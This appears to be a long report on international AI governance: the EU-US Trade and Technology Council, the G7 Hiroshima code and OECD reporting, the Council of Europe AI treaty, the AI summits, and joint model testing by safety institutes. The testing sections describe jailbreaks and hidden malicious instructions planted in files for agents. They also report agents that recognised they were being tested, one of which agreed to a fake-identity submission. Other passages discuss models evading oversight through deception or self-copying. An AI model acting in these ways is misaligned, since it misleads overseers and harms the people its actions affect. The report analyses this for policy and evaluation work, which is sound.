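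The council held its last ministerial meeting in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024. The results appear in the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) and the second edition of the shared glossary, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*.

| What the two sides announced | What had come of it by April 2024 |
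|---|---|
| Three expert groups | At work by May 2023 |
| Shared terminology | 65 terms in 2023; 13 new and 24 amended terms in 2024 |
| Survey of AI standards | A map of each side's part in standard-setting |
| Public store of metrics and test methods | No mention in the final statement |
| Tracker of existing and emerging risks | Still an intention in 2023; no mention in the final statement |
| Compatible tests of AI risks | No completed test in the final statement |
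| Voluntary code for companies | No transatlantic code; both sides encouraged use of the G7's |

The council therefore produced a glossary but not the tests the glossary was meant to support. In Leuven the AI Office and the new US AI Safety Institute also promised a regular dialogue, and they held a session in Washington on 11 July 2024. The main topics were how to mark AI-generated content, government computing facilities and weather modelling, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue*, published by NIST, the American standards agency that housed the institute. Tests for dangerous capabilities were not among the main topics, though both sides expressed interest in an international network on AI safety.

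No ministerial meeting followed. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) expected the new administration to ignore the council rather than abolish it. PISM's *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* noted in March 2025 that at least one scheduled meeting had already failed to take place. Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, saw no credible sign of American openness to such coordination in its *Lessons from the TTC for Europe's Foreign Economic Policy*.

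All six of the council's meetings took place under President Joe Biden, so Trump's return does not explain the missing tests. *Adaptation or Atrophy*, a 2024 assessment by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, had already found few groundbreaking results and gave the council more credit for the contacts it created between officials. Those contacts had no treaty or permanent staff to support them, so they depended on ministers who wanted to meet.

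### The G7's Hiroshima code

The G7's talks produced an actual code. Leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, and on 30 October they published two texts. The guiding principles are for everyone who develops or uses advanced AI. The code of conduct is for developers, who are to take eleven actions:

1. Find, assess and reduce risks throughout development, including by testing before release.
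2. Watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Publish what their systems can do, where they fail and which uses suit them.
4. Share information and report incidents to governments, researchers and other companies.
5. Adopt a policy for managing risks and disclose it.
6. Protect their systems against hackers, thieves and disloyal staff.
7. Help people recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks.
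8. Do research on safety and on reducing risks to society.
9. Build AI for problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Support international technical standards.
11. Check training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The first action makes the code more relevant to AGI than the OECD's principles were. It lists risks for developers to consider, including help with biological and other weapons, hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. However, the code sets no capability threshold at which a company must stop, and no penalty for ignoring it.

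Three of the G7's seven members (France, Germany and Italy) belong to the EU, so Europeans had a large share in the code. Other governments also readily supported it. The Friends Group of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) grew to 57 countries and one region, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study by researchers at the Brookings Institution, the Center for Democracy and Technology and elsewhere (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

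In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers agreed to monitor how companies applied the Hiroshima AI code of conduct, and the OECD designed a questionnaire to do this. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested it, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The final version came out at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

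### What companies reported

A company reporting under this framework gives written answers to 39 questions in seven groups. It explains how it identifies risks, how it manages them and protects its systems, what it publishes about its models, and who in the company is responsible when something goes wrong. The remaining questions are about labelling AI content, safety research and benefits to society. There is no page limit, and the company decides whether to describe one model or the whole organisation. The OECD then publishes the answers on its website.

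The OECD lists 25 reports for 2025. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and a large group of Japanese companies all filed. Only four reports came from the EU, two from Germany and one each from Denmark and Romania.

The OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger companies tended to consider risks to society as a whole, and many organisations had people deliberately attack their systems to find weaknesses. A few were looking into security problems connected with AGI, according to the OECD's summary in *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Marking AI content was less advanced. Most organisations told users in some way that AI was involved, but few had watermarks or similar tools in wide use.

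Several companies also told the OECD that writing a report had clarified who did what and improved communication between their engineers, lawyers and managers. The exercise thus had a small effect on companies' behaviour without a law.

Bogen and colleagues were more critical after reading 24 reports, surveying 110 people and holding interviews. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and only one concentrated on specific models. They would have given an official little information for comparing two frontier models.

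The questions were part of the problem, because many covered only whether an organisation did something, not how. Companies could answer that they had a privacy policy without explaining how they kept personal details out of training data. The developers of the largest models had the staff to answer fully, but they sometimes gave less detail than others and referred readers to documents on their own websites, which can change after the report is filed.

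The framework also attracted organisations that the code was not really intended for. Its definition of "advanced AI systems" is close to the OECD's definition of AI in general, so almost anyone who works with AI can take part. A Korean preparatory school filed reports in 2025 and 2026. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked several sections as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI systems. Broad participation may spread good habits, but it makes the number of reports a poor measure of how many frontier developers follow the code.

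### Where companies complied and what nobody could check

Companies were most willing to follow the parts of the code that matched what they already did. The large American developers had published safety policies and model descriptions before the first reports were due, and could link to them in those reports. Outsiders can confirm that these documents exist and compare them from year to year.

It is also easy to check whether an organisation has filed. In May 2026, while France held the G7 presidency, the OECD released a shorter and more structured version of the questionnaire, with separate questions for those who build models and those who use them. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). By the end of November, the OECD's list had 35 reports for the year. Thirteen came from the EU, ten of them from France, including one from RATP, which runs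 the Paris metro. Mistral, the French developer of large models, had promised a report but was not on the list. Amazon, which had filed the year before, was also missing. Both may still file, since the OECD accepts reports at any time.

Meta and xAI, two American developers of large models, are not on the list in either year. Participation was voluntary. Chinese developers could not have taken part, because an organisation must be based in a member country of the OECD or the Global Partnership, or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation, and China does not qualify on any of these grounds.

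It is much harder to know whether companies do what they report. The OECD warns that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what they submit, and listing a company does not certify that it complies with the code. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not clearly separate existing measures from those they were planning or trying out. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, so readers could not tell whether the tests had found anything or whether the safeguards worked.

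The OECD reports that participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports because it would punish honest companies and put others off. This objection has some merit, since in a voluntary system a developer that admits to a failed test may look worse than one that leaves it out. But customers and regulators who cannot rank the reports cannot use them to reward the developer with the better safeguards. Bogen and colleagues recommend a set of minimum answers, more numbers and stronger checks on the information. The OECD's new questionnaire makes the answers easier to compare, but the OECD still publishes them without checking them.

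## The Council of Europe's AI treaty, 2019 to 2026

The first binding international treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, which many people confuse with the EU because the two share a flag and two EU institutions have similar names. The Council of Europe is a separate organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states, including all 27 EU countries as well as Britain, Norway, Turkey and Ukraine. It drafts treaties, such as the European Convention on Human Rights and the data protection treaty Convention 108, and each state decides whether to ratify them. It cannot pass laws. The member governments take decisions in its Committee of Ministers, and members of national parliaments advise them in its Parliamentary Assembly.

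The Council of Europe's AI treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for short, is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, so it was not yet in force.

### Five years of drafting

In May 2019, the Committee of Ministers called for a study of possible AI rules, and that September it set up a preparatory committee, CAHAI (Stoyanova 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). CAHAI's feasibility study of December 2020 compared an ordinary convention, with concrete duties and individual rights, with a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves states to decide how to apply them. According to the study, more states would be willing to join a framework convention,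 and it would avoid detailed duties that might be premature or hinder innovation.

A second committee, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, negotiated the text between April 2022 and March 2024. In August 2022, the European Commission requested a mandate to negotiate for the EU (*Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations*, 2022). Its delegation included the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions and later criticised the final text. Eleven states that are not members of the Council of Europe also took part (the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel, the Holy See and five Latin American countries), as did 68 representatives of civil society and industry, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024).

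These 68 observers could attend the plenary meetings but not the drafting group, which only potential parties could join. Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician who followed the talks for the Parliamentary Assembly, complains in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2024) that the group settled some of the main compromises at the very end and left the plenary no time to analyse them. Stoyanova found that the public records of the plenary meetings do not show what individual states wanted.

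The most disputed question was whether the treaty should cover private companies. In the draft of December 2023, Option A covered companies and public bodies alike, while Options B and C gave governments looser duties towards companies. A later proposal would have covered companies by default but let a state opt out. Ævarsdóttir preferred Option A. She could have accepted an opt-out with strict conditions, because a state that did nothing would still have been fully bound. The drafting group chose a system with no default, in which each party declares how it will deal with companies.

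Her committee then proposed eleven amendments, including a narrower security exemption, protection for whistleblowers and a right to human review. None is in the treaty that the Committee of Ministers adopted on 17 May 2024. The EU, the United States, Britain and seven others signed it in Vilnius on 5 September, according to Eunews (2024).

### What a party has to do

The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, so it covers far more than frontier models. Article 3 requires each party to apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting for them, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures".

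According to the explanatory report, those measures may be voluntary, so a government could cite its companies' reports under the G7 code as at least part of its answer. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists declarations by three signatories as of late October 2026. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to companies in full, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The remaining signatories can wait until they ratify to make their declarations.

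A party does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, whoever carries them out, but these activities must still comply with international human rights law. The treaty excludes national defence entirely but covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. Ævarsdóttir objected to the blanket exemption for national security. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a government that invokes security must still show that its measure is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and she wanted the same test for AI. She also pointed out that parties need not report on how they use the exemption.

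Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to repeat the process throughout a system's life. "Where appropriate", the party must require tests before a system's first use and after major changes. It must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but it decides for itself which uses those are, whereas the AI Act lists prohibited practices.

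Articles 14 and 15 cover people harmed by AI. If an AI system has largely determined that a woman should lose her housing benefit, she must be able to get enough information to contest the decision and must have an authority to complain to. Governments must also "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

Each party must appoint an independent body to oversee compliance at home. The parties meet in a Conference of the Parties, which discusses problems and can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the treaty. A party reports to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The treaty creates no inspectors, court or penalties, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. A party can leave with little more than three months' notice.

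The Conference may still become more important than its formal powers suggest. Ævarsdóttir compares it with the arrangements under the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which also provided only for consultations. The parties to that convention set up a committee whose rules of procedure allowed it to assess how well each party was applying the text.

### One ratification out of five

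The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Four more ratifications are needed. The treaty would enter into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so if the fifth ratification arrived on 10 March 2027, that date would be 1 July.

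No EU country has signed the treaty. The Union signed alone, on the basis of its power over the single market, and its ratification will bind the 27 members within the Union's field of competence. The three ratifications required from Council of Europe members must therefore come from the 19 members outside the EU, unless EU countries decide to join separately. Fifteen of the 19 have signed, including Britain, Switzerland, Norway and Ukraine. A Council of Europe leaflet counts all G7 members among the signatories, although France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the EU's signature.

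The Council of the EU authorised signature on 28 August 2024, a week before the ceremony in Vilnius. It requested Parliament's consent in July 2025, and two parliamentary committees recommended consent in January 2026 by 77 votes to 19, with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament gave its consent on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The EU's next formal duty is to submit its first report to the Conference within two years of the treaty's entry into force.

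José Cepeda and Paulo Cunha, who led Parliament's work on the treaty, gave mainly political reasons for joining it. In *Recommendation on the draft Council decision on the conclusion*, Cepeda and Cunha (2026) argue that joining would anchor the AI Act in an internationally recognised framework and strengthen its legitimacy. They also wanted an international basis for demanding transparency from those whose systems can influence public debate and elections. They describe the treaty as a baseline that EU law already exceeds, so they did not expect it to raise standards inside the EU. Under the EU Council's decision on signing the treaty, the Union will implement it only through the AI Act and other EU law.

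Other parties to the treaty will share the AI Act's definition of AI and some of its general aims, but they do not have to copy its list of prohibited practices, risk classes or rules for general-purpose models. Commission president von der Leyen exaggerated when she greeted the signing by saying, as Eunews reports, that the Act "goes global".

### An unreleased frontier model under the treaty

A company could train a model more capable than any on the market and, without releasing it, have its own engineers use it to write code and run experiments. The treaty's definition of AI plainly includes such a model, but few of the treaty's duties clearly apply to it.

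| Provision | Effect before the model's release |
|---|---|
| Article 3(2) and 3(4), security and defence | Takes work for an intelligence agency or an army out of the treaty |
| Article 3(3), research and development | Exempts a system "not yet made available for use", unless its testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| Article 13, supervised test environments | Applies, but only calls on governments to make such environments possible |
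| Articles 14 and 15, remedies and safeguards | Do not apply while the research exemption does |
| Article 16(2), risk management | Mostly starts at release, when a government may require tests |
| Article 16(4), moratoria and bans | Concerns particular uses, not the training of a model |
| Article 25(2), exchange of information | Applies, and expressly includes risks found in research and in the private sector |

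When the exemption ends depends mostly on the phrase "made available for use", which the treaty does not define. If a model becomes available as soon as the company's own staff rely on it, the exemption ends early and the government has to address the risks of internal use. If the phrase means available to customers, a company could use a very capable model internally for months without any duties under the treaty. The second reading seems closer to the ordinary sense of releasing a product, but a government that wanted to supervise internal use could defend the first.

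Testing can also end the exemption. An experiment in which an AI agent got into strangers' computers and read their files would interfere with their privacy, so the treaty would apply. A test in a sealed laboratory of whether a model can help design a virus is harder to classify. Such a model might threaten many people's right to life, but the test itself affects nobody. If a model's danger were enough to end the exemption, the most capable systems would never be exempt, and the drafters gave no sign that they intended this.

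Once a developer releases a system, the system's design and development must "in principle" comply with the treaty too, according to the explanatory report. This gives developers a reason to document their risk work from the start. The requirement does not help if someone steals the model before release or if the developer never releases it.

Article 25(2) is the most useful provision for AGI because it applies to research that is otherwise exempt. Parties must exchange relevant information "as appropriate" about AI that may seriously affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If the AI Office learned that a developer's internal model had evaded its safeguards, the EU would have grounds to warn Japan or Canada once they were parties. But this duty falls on governments, and the treaty does not require companies to tell them anything.

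The treaty is also vague about human control. Article 8 requires "oversight", but not specifically by a human. Earlier drafts mentioned human review, and the explanatory report still describes systems with "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". That would be a serious requirement for AGI, but it appears only as an example of a safeguard, in a document that is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. Cepeda and Cunha considered the lack of a human oversight requirement relevant to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and wanted the EU to encourage other signatories to adopt the AI Act's oversight rules.

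Where the developer is based matters more than any of these details. The treaty does not currently apply to an American company, because the United States has signed but not ratified it. In the EU, the AI Act already applies. The EU's declaration also covers companies that place AI on the market, make it available or use it in the Union, but does not mention developing it.

### A weaker text in return for wider membership

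Critics believe that the negotiators gave away too much to bring in states from outside Europe. Ævarsdóttir does not name countries but confirms that "some negotiating States" would not accept equal rules for companies and public bodies. In January 2024 campaigners wrote to the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, that if parts of the treaty conflicted with US law, the United States should seek an exception for itself rather than ask every other country to give up safeguards. Instead, the treaty forbids all reservations except one for federal states, and puts the flexibility in the articles themselves, where any party can use it.

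The European Data Protection Supervisor warned in March 2024 that the text was so general and "largely declarative" that countries would apply it differently. The European network of national human rights institutions objected to repeated phrases such as "seek to ensure" and "where appropriate", and to the many references to domestic law, which it said undermined the purpose of a common standard.

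Non-European states cannot be responsible for all of this. CAHAI set out the case for a framework convention in 2020, more than a year before treaty negotiations began. The AI Act also exempts national security. Stoyanova finds that the negotiators lowered the level of protection, particularly by regulating companies only indirectly, but she does not think abstract duties are necessarily weak. Since the treaty requires AI to be consistent with human rights law, judges could make its principles more precise over time.

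Ævarsdóttir supported the treaty despite her objections. She argued that because AI crosses borders, a text that countries with different legal traditions can ratify is worth some loss of precision. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who had pushed for a stronger text, noted that the conventions on data protection and cybercrime became global benchmarks through the work of their committees. The AI treaty's preamble allows for supplementary instruments, so willing parties could later negotiate a protocol that sets thresholds for frontier models. Amending the treaty itself would be slower, because every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect.

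Of the eleven states outside the Council of Europe that took part in the talks, five have signed the treaty (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and none has ratified it. The United States looks very unlikely to ratify while Trump, who rejects international control of AI, is president. China took no part in the talks, and can join only after the treaty enters into force and only if every existing party agrees to invite it. Ævarsdóttir expected all Council of Europe members to apply the treaty fully to companies, but Ukraine has already used the flexible wording to declare that it will not.

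Britain, Japan and Canada are the best test of whether the concessions were worth making, since all three have signed and EU law does not bind their governments. The concessions secured their signatures, but none of the three has ratified the treaty, so it does not yet bind them. The only signatory to ratify is the EU, which already had a stricter law.

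## AI summits and joint testing by safety institutes, 2023 to early 2026

While the Council of Europe's negotiators were drafting their treaty, governments began a separate series of summits about the most capable AI models. They met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. The summits produced no binding text, but they led to written promises from companies, a regular scientific report and a network of government institutes that test models together.

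### Four summits and their declarations

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU accepted that people might lose control of advanced AI. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they attributed the danger to misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model might pursue aims its makers never intended. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and were especially worried about hacking and biotechnology. They set no limit on any model, but promised to gather evidence together and to write risk-based policies that each country would adapt to its own circumstances.

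The United States, China, the European Union and six EU countries (France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Under a note at the end, "countries" can include international organisations acting within their powers, so the EU could join without claiming powers that belong to its members.

Governments came closer to defining the danger at the Seoul summit. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration on the first day, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement on the second. Both texts are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers described two severe risks. A model might help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or it might "evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying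 itself without permission. The ministers planned to decide with companies when such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

France, Germany and Italy signed both Seoul texts, and Spain and the Netherlands signed the ministers' statement. China attended in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), but signed neither text.

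France widened the agenda and called its meeting the AI Action Summit. About 60 governments and organisations signed the Paris statement, including China, India, the EU and most EU members. The statement dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. On frontier risk, the signatories did little more than praise the two earlier summits and note the promises companies had made there. The statement did not include the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

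The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government wanted more practical clarity on global governance and thought the text did too little about national security. Vice-President JD Vance, who led the American delegation, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

The organisers had economic reasons for moving away from safety. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and Commission president von der Leyen presented a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU. Both argued that Europe could still catch up with the United States and China if it invested and simplified its rules. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. He expected far more capable systems within a few years and saw too little urgency about the risks. Governments can pursue investment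 and safety together, and Europe would have more influence in safety talks if it had leading developers of its own. But the ministers in Seoul had set themselves a task with a deadline, and they let it lapse in Paris.

India made sharing AI's benefits the main theme of its summit, which it called the AI Impact Summit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, endorsed the leaders' declaration for the EU. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) does not mention loss of control over AI. It is mostly about what Virkkunen and the Commission launched at the same time: an office to connect European companies with Indian technology workers, a competition to build large European models, and a call for hospitals to join a network for AI screening. The Commission also invited European companies and researchers to an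 expert forum on frontier AI that would map their work and its opportunities and challenges.

The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration after refusing to endorse the one in Paris. At the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that his government rejected global governance of AI. Its endorsement despite that position suggests that the declaration required little of the countries that endorsed it.

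### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. A few more had joined by February 2025, as the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records.

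The companies promised to manage severe risks, hold themselves accountable for doing so and be open about their methods. Each was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit that defined the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explained what the company would do to stay below them. A company that could not stay below them would not develop or release the model. This last promise goes further than anything governments have accepted for themselves at the summits. However, each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them.

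METR, an American organisation that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Ten of them were among the sixteen original signatories, including all the large American developers. Zhipu was not on the list, and neither was Mistral, the main European signatory, which was therefore ten months past the deadline.

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. In August 2025 some 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise of openness, because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing information on the model's safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments. Outsiders cannot tell whether any company has held back a model because of its threshold, and a company can also change the threshold, as Anthropic did in May 2026.

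At the earlier Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not yet given Britain's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments as an important step but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to a statement quoted by Tech Monitor.

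### The International Network and its two European seats

The leaders in Seoul also wanted a network of public institutes for AI safety. Germany and Italy were potential members at first, but the list of ten founding members that the United States confirmed in September 2024 included Kenya instead, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The other nine were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy take part only through the EU, as IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) notes. China, which had attended the Bletchley summit, is not a member.

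France is therefore the only EU country with a seat of its own. Its national institute, INESIA, brings together existing state bodies and has no regulatory powers. The AI Office represents the whole Union and enforces the AI Act against developers, so the Union can put better tests to use immediately. But developers may be more guarded with a tester that can also fine them.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its founding meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as the first chair. Its mission statement (2024) set four priorities: research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research, all of it on AI-generated content such as fake images, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024). The members also agreed that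 risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, iterative and reproducible, and should involve many parties, but these criteria do not define how much risk is acceptable.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflected the members' evolving priorities and the pace of AI development, and public trust is vital to the adoption of AI. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, noted that the group was the latest to drop "safety" from its name. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the American institute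 had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The change of name altered the work less than it might seem, because the members had been studying methods of measurement from the start.

### Three joint tests

The members have published three joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) recorded what each institute did in them and found no later test as of October 2026.

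| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models as agents; two others for hacking |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | Ten | Nine, for fraud and data leaks |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, multilingual questions | About 700 prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks; hacking | 156 tasks on fraud and data leaks; 119 on hacking |
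| Who ran the models | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Australia; Britain for hacking | Singapore, France, South Korea; Britain, Australia and the AI Office for hacking |
| Part of the AI Office | None recorded | Comments and some analysis | Ran hacking tests and analysed the records |
| Part of France | None recorded | Its own hacking test; checked French answers | Tasks, a different scoring method and a run of its own |

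The first joint test checked whether three institutes would get the same result. They deliberately used old, easy tests, but their results still differed. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's team first scored Llama at 89.9%, while the American team scored it at 96.4%. The teams shared their code and found that their programs read the model's answers differently and set different limits on their length. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

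Debugging could not remove a gap in the reading test scores that came from how the teams prompted the model. The model scored 82.7 with the American team, which wrote detailed instructions and had it reason step by step. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 for the Singaporean team and 73.3 for the British team. If a treaty set a capability threshold at 80 on such a test, the same model would cross it in the American test but not in the other two. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on how much effort testers should put into getting a model's best performance, as well as on the test itself.

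The second exercise, timed for the Paris summit, examined whether safeguards hold in different languages. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts and gave them to the two models. Another model then graded each answer as acceptable or not, and people who spoke the language checked the grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards in other languages tended to be weaker than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model would begin with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions.

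The automatic grader was not reliable enough to use alone. Adan and colleagues found that it disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Translation also caused problems, because a prompt full of English names is unnatural in Farsi. Each result came from a single run with few reviewers, so small differences between languages mean little.

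In a separate strand, Britain tested Mistral Large on a public set of hacking tasks and 13,000 prompts from an internal French test, with ten attempts at each. This time the institutes agreed on the software and instructions beforehand. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this made the review faster and the results easier to compare.

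The third exercise is the most relevant to loss of control, because it tested agents. In the strand on fraud and data leaks, the agents had simulated tools, such as a program for sending money, and could decide when to use them. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file or web page with a hidden malicious instruction. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the better agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one between 14% and 35%. These scores were well below those for conversation in the second exercise, though the models and tasks differed.

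The low scores overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent could also fail a task by refusing an innocent request or using a tool wrongly. In English, agents failed about 30% of the innocent tasks because they could not carry them out. The grading was also worse than before. The grades that two models gave the agents' behaviour differed from people's grades in 15% to 41% of cases, usually because the models were too lenient.

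Some agents seemed to realise they were being tested. In English, the reviewers found at least two such cases for one agent and five for the other. One agent agreed to submit a social security application under a fake identity, and described the task as an exercise with a fictional character. Unrealistic tools explain much of this. But a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, so a good result would not prove that the model is safe.

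For the hacking strand, the AI Office, Britain and Australia tested two open models on 119 tasks, changing one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference. One model reached its token limit in 81% of its failures on the harder tasks, but doubling the limit hardly helped. The choice of test mattered most. Results also varied between attempts. On the easier set, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, so a single run could have shown either success or failure on those tasks. Running more than five attempts added little certainty.

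The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) concludes that, in general, small changes in design can significantly affect results. That is true of the pilot, but the AI Office's own strand suggests that several settings do not significantly affect results. This is helpful for regulators, because testers in different countries may need to agree on only some of the details.

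Adan and colleagues use the AI Office as their example of "execution without design" because it ran tests that others had devised. France did more of the design work, and in July 2025 it tried out its own scoring method on a model it hosted. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built most of the tools for analysis. The published reports may give more space to the leaders' work, so the AI Office may have done more than the record shows. Even so, over eight months the AI Office moved from having no recorded role in the exercises to running models itself.

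### Common guidance and what it leaves out

After the third test, the members turned to writing guidance. By February 2026 they agreed that testers should state their aim in advance, report uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They had not settled whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, or how much testers should publish about dangerous abilities, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

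Their first full guide, *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026; the abbreviation stands for the network's new name), followed in July at a meeting in Seoul. It addresses the problem from the pilot, the difference between testing a model as people normally use it and trying to bring out its best performance. The guide recommends that testers always score answers in the same way. They may vary the prompts to find the limit of what a model can do, but should record each change. The guide also notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires valid and reproducible evaluations, so developers that follow the Code and outside testers who follow the guide work towards similar standards.

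The guide covers only existing automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how a model tends to behave when it has a choice. The omitted tests are the most relevant to the ministers' concern in Seoul that a model might deceive people or evade oversight. The members intend to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). INESIA contributed a paper on testing with limited resources, in which it advises evaluators to ask first what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision.

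### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, with Bengio as chair. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full report in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. In Seoul, the leaders said they intended to use such assessments to guide and align their policies.

The EU and more than two dozen countries, including France and Germany, each nominate a member of the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report. The panel members comment on the plan and the drafts, but the chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the writers decide what goes in. By contrast, governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers line by line. The AI report needs no such approval, so it can appear every year and include findings that a government dislikes, but no government has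 to accept its conclusions.

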